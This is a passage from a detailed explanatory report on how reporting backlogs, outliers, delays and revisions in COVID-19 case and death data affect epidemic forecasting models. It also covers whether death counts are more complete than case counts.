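The date of the spike also affects the forecast. A straight line fitted to these 14 days by least squares rises by 20 deaths a day and reaches 560 a day two weeks later. If the backlog had arrived on the seventh day, the line would fall by about 1.5 deaths a day. Google's loss can multiply each day's error by a factor that grows exponentially towards the present, so that the model follows recent conditions. This also gives a recent backlog more weight than an old one.

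The older deaths are also missing from the counts for the days when they occurred. If they occurred evenly over the 70 days before this period, the count for each of those days is 10 deaths too low. Running totals are too low until the backlog is added. A model trained on those totals has to fit a jump of 800 deaths in one day, although the jump only corrects an earlier error.

Google's model uses lagged counts of cases and deaths as covariates for the rates of infection, diagnosis and hospitalization, so a false spike from a backlog can change the model's inputs as well as its labels.

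### A reporting break or a turn in the epidemic

As with a change in ascertainment, the cause of a sudden rise cannot be determined from the published count alone. An increase of 700 could come from a backlog term of 700 in the observation equation or from enough additional people catching the virus at the right time.

The shape of the curve can help distinguish changes in reporting from changes in infections. Reporting delays spread one day's infections over several days of case counts. With the delays in the earlier example, 1,000 people who catch the virus on the same day would appear as 200, 500 and 300 cases on the next three days if every infection were reported. A spike confined to one day is therefore more likely to come from reporting, although mass testing in a prison can produce one from real infections. Steps and drifts are harder to interpret because a real wave can also raise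 the count and keep it high. The difference may become clear after a few weeks, but forecasters have to decide how to treat the change on the day it appears.

Arık and colleagues list rapid trend changes among their model's failures. The model could miss a sudden flattening or steepening of the case curve. They attribute some of these changes to "modifications in reporting practices" and others to factors that their covariates did not capture. A model should follow the new trend if the epidemic itself has changed, but not if only the reporting has.

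### Forecasts in states with reporting changes

Taylor and Taylor examined the effect of such breaks on real forecasts. They combined forecasts from 60 models, submitted to the Forecast Hub, of weekly and cumulative deaths one to four weeks ahead in the 50 states and the District of Columbia. They used several methods, such as the mean or median of all models, and scored the combined forecasts over roughly 18 months. To find reporting changes, they compared files of cumulative deaths that they had downloaded on various dates between June 2020 and January 2022.

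They found reporting changes in 15 places and name eight. Delaware, Ohio, Rhode Island and Indiana had moved deaths to earlier dates. Counts rose sharply in Oklahoma (in April 2021), Delaware (in July 2021), Missouri and Nebraska, and fell in West Virginia. The combined forecasts did noticeably worse in Ohio, Oklahoma, Nebraska and West Virginia.

The forecasts also did badly in Virginia and Oregon, where Taylor and Taylor had observed no such change. The pattern therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the reporting changes caused the errors. Virginia and Oregon may have had changes that did not appear in the incomplete set of files, or the epidemic there may have been hard to forecast. The scoring could also explain part of the pattern, because Taylor and Taylor compared every forecast with the counts available in January 2022. If a state moved deaths to earlier dates after a forecast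 was made, the forecast would score badly even if it matched the numbers published at the time.

When Taylor and Taylor left out the eight states, the results improved for every method of combining forecasts, but the overall conclusions stayed the same. They call the effect of reporting changes minor, but they were comparing methods by their average results over many states. The effect on forecasts for a single state, such as Ohio, could still be large.

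In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) also found that most models coped with sudden changes in reporting. They compared 28 models over 79 weeks, including a baseline whose median forecast repeats the latest week's deaths. In the example above, where weekly totals go from 700 to 1,400, the baseline would forecast another 1,400. Its largest errors tended to follow outliers of this kind, such as a state's release of many old deaths, but the other models generally showed no unusual errors after such weeks. Cramer and colleagues suggest that the methods used in these models, possibly including adjustments to recent data, made them robust.

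*An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) shows an example in which reported cases spiked while the epidemic was declining, and several case forecasts spiked with them. Forecasts can therefore reproduce a reporting error, and combining several of them does not protect against the error if they all reproduce it. This single example does not establish how often this happened.

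### Moving events back to earlier dates

The most natural way to correct a backlog is to reassign its events to the correct dates. Cramer and colleagues report that Johns Hopkins tried to do this for large backlogs if it knew when the deaths had occurred or would normally have been reported. It left other anomalies in the final data. Modellers cannot always tell what caused a spike. *Critical Periods, Critical Time Points and Day-of-the-Week Effects in COVID-19 Surveillance Data* reports that the researchers could not explain several spikes in deaths in one Massachusetts county.

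Without the dates of death, any way of spreading the 700 deaths over earlier days relies on a guess about the shape of the epidemic. If most of them occurred during a peak two months earlier, an even spread makes that peak too low and the quiet weeks after it too high. Spreading them in proportion to the deaths already reported keeps the shape of the curve, but assumes that the health department missed the same share of deaths every day.

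The model that uses the Santa Barbara figures applies the same idea to smaller faults. It applies downward corrections to earlier days and keeps the latest cumulative total. It also averages a run of zeros with the next count above zero, so if Saturday and Sunday show zero and Monday shows 300, each day becomes 100. That suits nearby Riverside County, which published nothing at weekends. But if a small county really had no cases for six days and then seven from one household, the same rule changes the record to one case a day for seven days.

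All these corrections use information that arrives later. For example, forecasters can't average the weekend's counts with Monday's until Monday's count is reported. A model trained on corrected data will therefore still receive uncorrected counts for the latest days, which its forecast depends on most.

### Detecting outliers

When the true dates are unknown, modellers often look for counts that differ too much from neighboring counts. A simple rule discards anything more than three standard deviations from the mean. Bao and colleagues applied a version of this rule to the ratio of observed to fitted growth when they calculated the uncertainty of their county forecasts. This ratio can become unrealistically high where there are few deaths.

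The rule is weak in short windows because an outlier inflates the standard deviation it is measured against. In a window of n days, no count can lie more than (n − 1)/√n sample standard deviations from the mean. For ten days the limit is 2.85, so a rule of three standard deviations can never flag a count, however large the backlog. In the 14-day example, the spike lies 3.5 standard deviations from the mean, so the rule flags it. If a second backlog of 700 were reported in the same two weeks, each spike would lie only 2.4 standard deviations from the mean, and the rule would flag neither.

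*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* used three methods to detect outliers, each over 21 days. One compared counts with a rolling median. The other two separated the series into a trend and a remainder, and one of these also allowed for a regular repeating pattern. The study counted a day's value as an outlier when at least two methods flagged it. Outliers appeared in 686 of 27,489 combinations of week and place (2.5%). Leaving out those weeks and the weeks after them gave comparable results, so outliers do not explain the study's findings on the accuracy of case forecasts. This conclusion does not extend to slow drifts, which the methods are not designed to catch.

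Real surges can look like outliers too. If cases double every five days, the median of the past 21 days is the count from ten days ago, which is a quarter of today's. A rule that rejects anything above three times the median would reject every new count in the fastest phase of the wave. Centering the window on the day being checked avoids much of this problem, but it requires ten days of future data.

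*Modeling and tracking Covid-19 cases using Big Data analytics* describes a filter that removes negative values and limits each day's count to 1.25 times the highest recent count. The paper argues that growth above 25% a day would imply that each infected person infects more than ten others, which is too fast for a real epidemic. This argument is reasonable for sustained growth in a large population, but a county with 20 cases a day that finds 80 during a nursing home outbreak would show only 25 on the first day. The filter would also reduce the 800 deaths in the backlog example to 125. Unless someone moves the other 675 to earlier dates, they disappear from the training data.

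### People who review the anomalies

Joshi and colleagues work at Delphi, a Carnegie Mellon University research group that collects public health data and checks up to five million data points a day. They first tried automatic alerts for counts far from the recent average. The system raised tens of thousands of alerts daily, and reviewers went back to inspecting the data by hand, often guided by the news. These reviewers missed important events, especially in smaller regions.

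The replacement ranks data points by how far they depart from what reviewers expect, so reviewers can start with the most unusual and stop when the rest look unimportant. In a three-month trial, it made reviewers 54 times as efficient as the older approach. Joshi and colleagues leave people to judge whether an unusual count is a reporting error or the start of an outbreak. Reviewers may know, for example, that a sudden rise in hospitalizations followed a new policy on how hospitals record them, while an automatic method might take several days to adapt to such a change. The trial did not test whether models trained on the reviewed data made more accurate forecasts.

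Reviewers can flag an anomaly instead of deleting it. *Development of the United States Environmental Protection Agency's Facilities Status Dashboard* describes a dashboard the agency built to follow local conditions around its offices. Staff reviewed outliers every week. They rarely changed a value, but they flagged outliers likely to affect the trend. Modellers who receive both the number and the flag can decide how to treat the anomaly themselves.

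### Masking and robust losses

A modeller can also leave the data unchanged and adjust the training instead. Google's loss function contains an indicator that is 1 where a count exists and 0 where it does not, which allows the model to train on states that publish no hospital data. Setting the indicator to 0 on the day of a backlog would mask that day's label. In the 14-day example, the remaining days all have a count of 100, so their mean is also 100. For nowcasting, *Nowcast-It* similarly advises excluding or otherwise managing weeks with backlogs or unusually long delays.

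Masking discards that day's 100 genuine deaths along with the backlog and leaves the counts for earlier days too low. It works poorly for running totals because every later total still includes the 700 deaths. Someone also has to choose which days to mask, which carries the same risk of hiding a real surge.

A robust loss avoids that choice by limiting how much any one label can influence the model. Under absolute error, a miss of 700 has no more influence than a miss of 7. The Huber loss treats small misses like squared error and large ones like absolute error. With the boundary at 50 deaths, the best constant for the backlog example is 103.8, compared with 150 for squared error. Arık and colleagues note that their framework accepts other losses, but they used squared error for their single-number forecasts.

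Allowing for noisier data does not necessarily make a loss robust to outliers. A negative binomial distribution, which Temfack and Wyse use for their Irish cases, gives a count of 800 a higher probability than a Poisson distribution does. But if the model predicts one constant, its best estimate under either distribution is still the mean, 150. The wider distribution mainly increases the uncertainty around that wrong estimate.

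Robust losses respond slowly to real change. If deaths truly double from 100 to 200 on day 11 and stay there, by day 14 the two-week mean has risen to 129 while the median is still 100. The median will not reach 200 until more than half of the window lies after the change. A more flexible model can respond sooner, but it still needs several high counts to outweigh the old ones.

Google's model also limits the effect of spikes by penalizing abrupt changes in the acceleration of its case and death curves. Arık and colleagues chose acceleration because penalizing changes in speed would favor straight lines, which cannot follow rapid growth. The penalty discourages fitting a one-day spike, but it applies equally to a sharp turn in the real epidemic.

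Combining models involves the same trade-off between robustness and speed. Taking the median of their forecasts limits the influence of a few models that react badly to a backlog, but also of a few that detect a real turn first. Taylor and Taylor found that the median of all models' forecasts had a weighted interval score about 7% better than the mean for weekly deaths and 43% better for cumulative deaths. They attribute the difference to outlying forecasts, which can come from data updates and new definitions as well as model errors. The Forecast Hub had switched from the mean to the median in July 2020.

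### Telling the model about the change

When the date of a new definition is known, a modeller can add a change indicator, a covariate that is 0 before that date and 1 after it. An indicator suits lasting changes, for which masking would have to remove all the data on one side of the change. In Google's model, suppose a wider definition raises a county's ascertainment from 20% to 25% while undetected people recover at 8% a day. The diagnosis rate then has to rise from 2% to 2.67% a day, and an indicator with a weight of 0.37 produces that rise.

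Google's model shares its covariate weights across places, so an indicator for "new definition" would have the same weight everywhere. West Virginia's change lowered the count and Hubei's raised it, so a shared weight would average opposite effects. Each change needs its own weight, which the model must estimate from one place's data. The indicator would also alter modeled transmission, as a location bias does, unless it belonged to a separate observation model.

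The method also requires time. A model can separate a step in reporting from a real change in infections when it has months of data on both sides of the step, but not in the first week. If a state widens its definition on Monday and infections start to rise the same day, the indicator can absorb the whole increase, and the model will forecast a flat epidemic at the start of a wave.

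## Late and revised counts

The latest counts are provisional, even in a week without a backlog or a new definition. Reports of some cases and deaths from the past few days have not yet reached the health department, and staff will still correct or reclassify others. Later changes to published counts, called revisions or backfill, are most likely for the newest counts.

*Nowcast-It* gives typical reporting delays of several days for influenza and Ebola, months for tuberculosis, and years for AIDS. The harm a delay does depends on both its length and how fast the disease spreads. Reports of COVID-19 hospital deaths in England usually arrived only a few days late, but *Joint Bayesian Nowcasting of Severe Acute Respiratory Illness and COVID‐19 Positives* notes that even this delay was a serious problem because the epidemic changed so quickly.

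### The reporting triangle

Suppose 80 people die of a disease in week 1, 90 in week 2 and 100 in week 3. The health department learns of 60% of deaths in the week they occur, another 30% one week later and the last 10% the week after that. At the end of week 3, its records look like this:

| Week of death | Reported the same week | One week later | Two weeks later | Total so far | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
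| 1 | 48 | 24 | 8 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 54 | 27 | not yet known | 81 | 90 |
| 3 | 60 | not yet known | not yet known | 60 | 100 |

Each row is an event date and each column is a delay. Statisticians call this table a reporting triangle because its known entries form a triangle. Deaths rose by 11% in week 3, but the totals reported so far (80, 81 and 60) show a 26% fall that week. A model that extends the latest weekly change would forecast 44 deaths for week 4, while complete counts would give 111. By the time week 3 is complete, newer weeks are incomplete, so the false decline is always at the end of the series.

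A series dated by report avoids this false decline because it counts each death in the week it was published, along a diagonal of the triangle, instead of adding late deaths to earlier weeks. The 95 deaths published during week 3 include 60 from that week, 27 from week 2 and 8 from week 1. Because 35 of them happened in earlier weeks, the series responds late when the epidemic starts to grow or shrink. The Johns Hopkins death counts that trained Google's model were dated by report. Modellers therefore often have to choose between correct dates and more complete recent counts.

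An unusual choice of date can make recent counts even less complete. Germany counted COVID-19 hospitalizations by the day local authorities registered the case, even if the patient entered hospital much later. *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts* explains that the wait between registration and admission added to the delay in reporting the admission. The counts could take weeks or months to stabilize, according to *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany*, although the authorities set the level of restrictions using thresholds for this indicator.

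### Dividing by completeness

Nowcasting means estimating the final values of recent, incomplete counts. The simplest method divides each count by its completeness, which *Quantifying, Understanding, and Correcting for Delays in Routine Dengue Case Reporting* defines as the share of the final count reported at a given delay. In the triangle, week 2 is 90% complete and week 3 is 60% complete, so the estimates are 81 / 0.9 = 90 and 60 / 0.6 = 100, which match the final counts.

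The percentages have to come from older rows. Insurers face the same problem with claims for accidents that nobody has reported yet. *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (Wilsens, Antonio and Claeskens, 2025) describes one of their tools, the chain ladder method, as estimating growth factors from past reporting. In weeks 1 and 2 together, the department knew of 102 deaths at first and 153 a week later, a factor of 1.5. Week 1 then grew from 72 to 80, a factor of 1.11. Multiplying the 60 deaths of week 3 by both factors gives an estimate of 100.

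Dividing by completeness also magnifies chance variation. If each of 100 deaths has a 60% chance of having been reported by now, the standard deviation is about 5 for the number reported and about 8 for the estimate. At 10% completeness, it is 3 for the number reported and 30 for the estimate. Seven reported deaths would give an estimate of 70, and 13 would give 130, although neither count would be unusual when the true number is 100.

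Some revisions also lower the count. *Flusion* (2024), which describes an influenza forecasting model, examines revisions to hospital admission counts. Most were small, but one reduced a count from 44 to 5. A method that only adds missing reports would have moved that count further from its final value.

A modeller can use completeness in training in two ways. One is to train on the nowcasts (80, 90 and 100) as if they were reported counts, but this hides that the last two are estimates. The other is to keep the published counts as labels and include completeness in the observation model. If the model then predicts 100 deaths for week 3, its predicted published count is 60, which matches the label. Without either adjustment, the correct prediction of 100 has a squared error of 1,600. Weighting recent days more heavily, as Google's loss allows, would increase the effect of that error on training.

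### When the delays change

The correction depends on accurate completeness figures, and completeness can change within weeks. Stoner, Economou and Halliday (2020), in *A Powerful Modelling Framework for Nowcasting and Forecasting COVID-19 and Other Diseases*, studied COVID-19 deaths in English hospitals. In five of the seven regions, the share of deaths reported within two days rose from around 50% to around 70% between 8 and 22 April 2020.

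Suppose a region had 100 deaths a day throughout that period. Of the deaths on 22 April, 70 would be known after two days. Dividing by the old completeness of 50% gives 140, a false rise of 40%. If reporting had instead slowed from 70% to 50%, the same method would have given 71, a false fall of 29%.

The newest row of the triangle is not enough on its own to detect such a change. In the East of England, hospitals reported similar numbers of deaths in the first reporting period for 2 May and 4 May 2020, but the final total was much higher for 2 May. There was no clear sign of this difference in the data available on the evening of 4 May.

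One response is to estimate completeness only from recent data. NobBS, a widely used nowcasting method, can do this with a sliding window. A short window adapts faster but contains fewer deaths, so its estimates are noisier. *Gaussian Process Nowcasting* (2021) states that NobBS cannot pick up fast changes in reporting delays, and proposes a more flexible model for COVID-19 deaths.

### Modelling delays by region and weekday

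Stoner and colleagues instead model the change in delays directly. Their method has one part for the deaths and another for the reporting. In the first part, the expected number of deaths in each region follows a smooth curve over time, and the final daily count varies around it with a negative binomial distribution. The second part describes S, the share of a day's deaths that hospitals have reported after a delay of d days:

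probit(S) = ψ(region, d) + γ(region, date) + ξ(region, weekday)

The probit function turns a share between 0 and 1 into a number that can take any value, so the terms can be added. The first term, ψ, is the region's usual delay curve. The second, γ, allows for gradual changes in reporting speed. The third, ξ, accounts for the weekday of the death, because many English hospitals had fewer administrative staff at weekends.

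A change in γ shifts the whole delay curve at once. An increase of 0.52 raises shares of 25%, 50% and 90% to 44%, 70% and 96%, respectively. The model can therefore use data on short delays to adjust its estimates for longer ones.

The model then takes the delays in order and predicts, at each one, what share of the deaths still missing will be reported. In the triangle above, 40 of the 100 deaths are missing after the first week and 30 of them are reported in the second, so the share is 75%. Stoner and colleagues let this share vary at random by more than it would if each death were reported independently, since a hospital may report a batch of deaths together.

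The hierarchical model gives each region its own curves but pulls them towards a shared national curve. Estimates for a region with few deaths can therefore draw on data from other regions. *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria* (Günther, Bender and colleagues, 2020) also uses a hierarchical model, in which delays vary over time and by weekday.

To test the method, Stoner and colleagues simulated running it daily from 15 April to 4 May 2020, using only the deaths known on each day. They compared its estimates of that day's deaths with the number reported within 14 days. The method's root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) was 13 deaths, compared with 17 to 19 for three versions of existing methods, including NobBS with a 14-day window. Its 95% prediction intervals were 48 deaths wide on average, compared with 70 to 83 for the others, and contained 96%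 of the final counts.

A simpler version, with the same curves but a cruder description of random variation in the delays, had an error of 12 and intervals 58 deaths wide. The accuracy therefore came mainly from the curves for deaths and delays, while the more detailed treatment of random variation narrowed the intervals. The test covers only 20 days, when deaths were falling. Stoner and colleagues fitted each region separately for this comparison, so the results do not measure the benefit of sharing information between regions.

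The COVID-19 model took 10 to 20 minutes to run, and a related model supplied weekly estimates to the British government's pandemic modelling group. Many health departments still do not use such methods. In *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the methods' complexity, a lack of suitable documentation and technical barriers. They also note that researchers have no standard benchmarks for comparing new nowcasting methods.

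### Filling in the triangle with machine learning

The delay model for England has terms for region, date and weekday, which Stoner and colleagues had to choose in advance. Wilsens and colleagues wanted to include many more characteristics, such as a patient's age or whether a day is a public holiday, without specifying how each one affects the delay. Their method builds on expectation-maximisation, a general procedure for fitting models to incomplete data.

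The procedure alternates between two steps. The expectation step fills in the missing entries of the triangle using the current estimates of how many events occur and how long they take to be reported. The maximisation step refits both estimates to the completed table. Because the table now has no gaps, the occurrence and delay models can be trained separately.

In the small triangle, the starting estimates for the three weeks are the totals so far: 80, 81 and 60. Of the 221 known deaths, 73% were reported in the same week, 23% a week later and 4% two weeks later. These shares overstate the speed of reporting because the newer rows contain only fast reports. The first expectation step adds 60 × (23% + 4%) = 16 missing deaths to week 3, raising its total to 76. Refitting the delays to the completed table lowers the same-week share from 73% to 68%, so the next step adds more. The estimate for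 week 3 rises to 85, then 90, and eventually reaches 100.

The chain ladder method gives the same answer with less work, but expectation-maximisation allows almost any kind of model in the second step. Wilsens and colleagues compare generalised linear models (a form of regression), neural networks and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Training the machine-learning models from scratch in every round made the results swing back and forth, so they start each neural network from the previous round's weights and add new trees to the existing XGBoost model.

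In simulations with known delays, XGBoost came closest to the true values, but all three kinds of model did worse on the last two days of the simulated period, which were coded as the end or beginning of a month. The models fitted the low counts on those days as an effect of the time of month, when the counts were low because reports had not arrived yet. XGBoost corrected part of this error and the other two did not. The same error can arise with any covariate that changes at the end of the training data.

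Wilsens and colleagues then trained the models on 133,157 Argentine COVID-19 cases with symptoms that began between May 2020 and 1 October 2021, and tested them on 171,384 cases from the following three and a half months. XGBoost again fitted best. On a geometric average, it gave the delay that occurred about 27% more probability than the regression model did. The data contained only people who had the disease, so this mainly tested the delay model and provides little evidence of how well the method estimates the number of cases.

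Reporting in Argentina was faster in the test period than in the training period. All three models underestimated the share of quick reports and overestimated the share of slow ones. Wilsens and colleagues suggest that reporting sped up because people had become more familiar with testing and the surveillance system had become more efficient. No covariate tracked these changes, so more flexible models could not correct for them.

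### How large the revisions are

A reporting triangle needs the date of each event and the date it was reported, which public datasets often lack. Researchers can instead save a copy of the published data every week and compare the copies. Each copy is a data vintage, the version of a dataset as it stood on a given date.

In *Back2Future*, Kamarthi, Rodríguez and Prakash (2021) tracked revisions to weekly COVID-19 deaths and 20 other signals in the 50 US states, including hospital admissions, test results, mobility and survey answers. For each signal, state and week from June to December 2020, they recorded the first published value and all later revisions, which produced more than 30,000 sequences.

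They define the backfill error after r weeks of revision as

backfill error = |value after r weeks − final value| / |final value|

The stability time is the point after which the backfill error stays below 5%. In one example, a count first appears as 223, changes to 236, stays there for another week and then rises to 404, where it remains. The backfill errors are 45%, 42%, 42% and 0%. The fourth published value is the first stable one, so the stability time is 4.

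Kamarthi and colleagues averaged the error of the first published value for each signal, and the median of these averages was 32%. The error ranged from an average of 1.6% for the five least revised signals to 1,743% for the five most revised. Errors far above 100% occur when the final value is small. For example, the influenza revision from 44 admissions to 5 has a backfill error of 780%.

Deaths were much more stable, with an average error of about 5%, and took about three weeks to settle, compared with an average of about four weeks for the other signals. The low error is expected for deaths dated by report, because a death reported late does not change an earlier week's count. It does not mean that 95% of the people who died in a given week appeared in that week's figure. Large revisions occurred occasionally. In the first week of June 2020, the error in the national death count was 48%.

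For a model like Google's, which computes its rates from covariates, revisions to the inputs may therefore matter more than revisions to the death labels. Suppose a model learns from final data that 100 hospital admissions in a week lead to 10 deaths later. If a later week also has 100 admissions but the first published count is 32% too low, the model receives 68 and forecasts 6.8 deaths, although the relationship it learned is correct. Training it on first published inputs paired with final deaths would avoid this error as long as the pattern of revisions stayed the same.

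### Learning from past revisions

Kamarthi and colleagues found that revision sequences from different states and signals often had similar shapes. Their method, also called Back2Future, uses these similarities to correct the forecasts of an existing model. It needs only the model's past forecasts and can therefore work with any kind of model. It has four steps:

1. It builds a graph with a node for every signal in every state, 1,050 in all, and connects the pairs with the most similar past revisions. The measure of similarity allows one sequence to run faster or slower than another.
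2. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one value at a time and keeps a numerical summary of what came before, processes each revision sequence. After every value, the graph mixes each node's summary with those of its neighbors. For the current week, which has only a first value, the network predicts the next revisions and uses its own predictions as further input.
3. A second recurrent network processes the forecasting model's record: its past forecasts, the deaths first published for those weeks and the revised deaths.
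4. A final network combines both summaries, giving more weight to the signals that matter most for the forecast, and produces a correction γ between −1 and 1. The corrected forecast is the original one multiplied by 1 + γ.

If a model forecasts 200 deaths and γ is 0.08, the corrected forecast is 216. Because γ is limited to values between −1 and 1, the corrected forecast can range from zero to double the original. Kamarthi and colleagues considered this range sufficient because fewer than 0.6% of death counts had a backfill error above 100%.

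They tested the method on five leading models from the Forecast Hub, including its ensemble, over the first half of 2021, retraining it each week on the data available at the time. The paper's abstract gives a gain of 6.65% to 11.24% for the top models, but the table of results does not support that range. In the table, the mean absolute error falls by 5.3% for the ensemble's two-week forecasts and by 4.4% for its four-week forecasts. For the other four models, the reductions range from 3.3% to 10.3%. The text attributes the 11.24% gain to a model from the University of Massachusetts, but the table shows reductions of 5.4% and 3.3% for that model.

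Every model in the table still improved. Two simpler networks that received no revision histories made the forecasts worse in almost every comparison, so the gain does not come just from adding another network. Networks that used the revisions but ignored the model's past forecasts had mixed results, with gains of a few percent at best. Back2Future needed about six weeks of revision data before its gains levelled off, so it would be little use at the very start of an epidemic.

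*Improving Epidemic Analyses with Privacy-Preserving Integration of Sensitive Data* (2025) trains a neural network to predict final case counts from sequences of provisional reports. In data from Bogotá, the network's estimates were closer to the final counts than those of a standard recurrent network, especially for the most recent periods.

### Google's model with later data

Arık and colleagues tested how much their model might gain from better data. They normally trained it on the counts available on the forecast date and scored it against the counts published at the end of the forecast period, 14 days later. For three forecast dates in June 2020, they repeated this with the October version of the data. The table shows the MAE for deaths by state.

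| Forecast date | Data of the day | October data | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | 32.8 | 29.6 | 10% |
| 9 June | 28.8 | 23.2 | 19% |
| 16 June | 31.4 | 20.9 | 33% |

Arık and colleagues interpret these results as showing their model's potential with better data. But they used the October data for both training and scoring, so better training labels may not explain the whole gain. Suppose the model forecasts 100 deaths for a state, which first reports 80 and later corrects the count to 100. The error falls from 20 to 0, although neither the model nor its forecast has changed.

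Arık and colleagues could have separated the two effects by training one model on the data available at the time and another on the October version up to the same date, then scoring both against the October counts. Even that comparison would mix the effect of better labels with that of better inputs, because past cases and deaths are also covariates. The three forecast periods also overlap, so they provide less evidence than three independent tests would. No one could have achieved the October results in June, because the model used corrections that did not exist yet. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026) examines this advantage in newer forecasts.

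### Revisions during New Zealand's winter of 2025

In *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand*, Plank, Young and colleagues (2026) describe 15 weekly reports they produced for health officials between June and October 2025. The reports covered COVID-19, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung infections. One model estimated current trends and another forecast the next 28 days. After the season, they refitted the trend model for COVID-19 cases to the final data, but only up to the last day available for each original report. The model and cut-off dates stayed the same, so any difference in the estimates came from revisions to the data.

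Health authorities regularly revised the latest week's COVID-19 case counts upwards the following week. In late July, these revisions were large, and the live estimates showed cases falling faster than they were. The error mattered more because the growth rate of the epidemic had briefly increased. Cases also peaked at only about 28 a day, so a few late reports could noticeably change the trend.

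For most reports, by contrast, the live estimates of COVID-19 hospitalizations were higher than the estimates made after the season. Officials first classified admissions using a fast hospital database that included probable COVID-19 cases. When the final medical coding arrived, they removed some patients whose admission was unrelated to the disease. They also added missing admissions and often revised the count for the same day several times. Dividing by a completeness below 100% would have made these estimates worse. Counts of influenza and RSV admissions changed much less, and the live estimates for them were closer to the final ones.

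Despite the revisions, the forecasts' 95% intervals contained 99.5% of the later daily case counts and 97.7% of the hospitalization counts. Coverage was this high partly because the intervals were wider than necessary, so it does not show that the revisions were harmless.

Plank and colleagues propose correcting for revisions in future seasons by estimating P(n, m, s), the probability that the final count for a day will be n if the published count is m after s days. This method allows for revisions in both directions and gives a range of possible final counts. For example, if a day's count is 20 after three days, the model could give some probability to a final count of 18 and more to 22 or 23. They could not do this before the 2025 season because they had only one dataset for earlier years, with no record of how the counts had changed. The 15 rounds of data they received that winter are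 the first they can use to estimate these probabilities.

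## Whether death counts are more accurate than case counts

Arık and colleagues at Google trained their forecasting model on two main labels and gave deaths more weight because death counts are "considered to be more accurate than confirmed case counts". They cite two papers from 2020 in support.

Death counts usually miss a smaller share of events than case counts do, but they have more random noise relative to their size and reflect older infections, such as those of a month ago. A count that misses a constant share of events still shows the right trend, even if its level is wrong. Which count misses a steadier share depends on the period, and on whether the model uses deaths to forecast later deaths or to estimate how many people are infected.

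### How complete the counts are

The main argument for trusting death counts more than case counts is that deaths from a disease are more likely to be recorded than infections. Many infections never lead to a test. People who die have usually been very ill, which makes a test more likely. Even without a positive test, someone who dies of COVID-19 in a country with good death registration gets a death certificate, and a doctor can name the disease on it.

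An official American review came to a similar view. ASPE's *Quality of Federal COVID-19 Data* (2022), from the planning and evaluation office of the US health department, rated five kinds of data on six criteria. It ranked death-certificate data highest and testing data lowest. Its ratings for testing, cases and deaths were:

| Criterion | Testing | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | Meets | Meets | Meets |
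| Timeliness | Meets | Meets | Partly meets |
| Granularity (detail by place and type of patient) | Does not meet | Does not meet | Meets |
| Accuracy and reliability | Does not meet | Partly meets | Meets |
| Coherence (consistent definitions and methods) | Partly meets | Partly meets | Partly meets |
| Credibility | Partly meets | Partly meets | Meets |

The review is weaker evidence about training labels than the table suggests. Death certificate data ranked highest, but Google trained its model on the Johns Hopkins series, and ASPE found that death counts from compilers like Johns Hopkins differed from one another for the same reasons as their case counts.

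ASPE also judged accuracy largely by how many records included the patient's details, because testing it directly would have required checking every local source. Race was recorded for 99% of deaths and 74% of cases. But a model trained on totals does not use race, and complete records of the known COVID-19 deaths do not show how many others went unrecognized.

In many countries the number of unrecognized deaths was large. *Data around COVID-19 is a mess and here's why that matters* (Cornish, Jerving and Ravelo, 2020) quotes the head of an international programme on death registration, who estimated that systems in the Indo-Pacific region typically missed 50% to 80% of all deaths. The problem has continued since the pandemic. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) reports that about 61 million people died in 2023, and that only about 12 million of those deaths, a fifth, have meaningful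 information on the cause.

A death can be registered with the wrong cause. In *Measuring misclassification of Covid-19 as garbage codes*, physicians in three Brazilian state capitals reviewed the medical charts for 1,365 deaths in hospitals and other health facilities. The original records gave vague or related causes, such as unspecified pneumonia, sepsis or respiratory failure. The physicians identified COVID-19 in 17.3% of deaths among people under 60 and 25.5% among older people. Applying these shares to similar deaths across Brazil would add 37,163 deaths to the national COVID-19 total.

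Death counts also depend on testing, although less than case counts do. *All-Cause Excess Mortality During the COVID-19 Pandemic in a Rural Area*, a study from north India, lists a lack of tests among the reasons countries missed COVID-19 deaths, along with differing definitions, patients who avoided hospitals, and politics.

### Excess mortality as a check

Excess mortality is the number of deaths from all causes minus the number expected without the pandemic. Calculating it requires neither test results nor recorded causes of death, so it provides a partly independent check on reported COVID-19 deaths. As *Demographic Analysis of Mortality Changes Associated With the COVID‐19 Pandemic in Japan* explains, researchers typically estimate the expected number, called the baseline, by fitting a statistical model to deaths in earlier years and projecting it forward.

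Suppose a country expects 1,000 deaths in a week, records 1,200, and attributes 120 of them to COVID-19. The excess is 200, and reported COVID-19 deaths are 60% of it. If the baseline should have been 1,040, the excess is 160 and the share is 75%, so raising the baseline by 4% lowers the excess by 20%. *Assessing COVID-19 Mortality in Serbia's Capital* estimates 3,175 excess deaths in Belgrade for 2020, with a 99% interval from 1,715 to 4,094.

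Excess deaths also differ from COVID-19 deaths. *India's death toll in 2021 during the COVID-19 pandemic* divides the excess into reported COVID-19 deaths, missed COVID-19 deaths, deaths from other causes related to the pandemic, and deaths from its long-term effects. Only the missed COVID-19 deaths are an error in the reported count. The paper cites an estimate that about 66% of excess deaths in the United States were attributable to COVID-19. Deaths from other causes can also fall during a pandemic, which lowers the excess. In Belgrade, deaths among children and young people were about 22% below the expected number in 2020.

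WHO estimates 22.1 million excess deaths worldwide from 2020 to 2023, compared with 7.0 million reported COVID-19 deaths. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*, published in 2025, tries to count only deaths from the disease itself, including those that official records had assigned to other causes, and estimates 18.0 million between 2019 and 2023. The reported total is 32% of WHO's estimate and 39% of the second.

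Even these low shares are higher than the estimated 13% of infections, cited earlier, that case counts captured up to September 2020. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different places and periods, but it supports the view that death counts are more complete.

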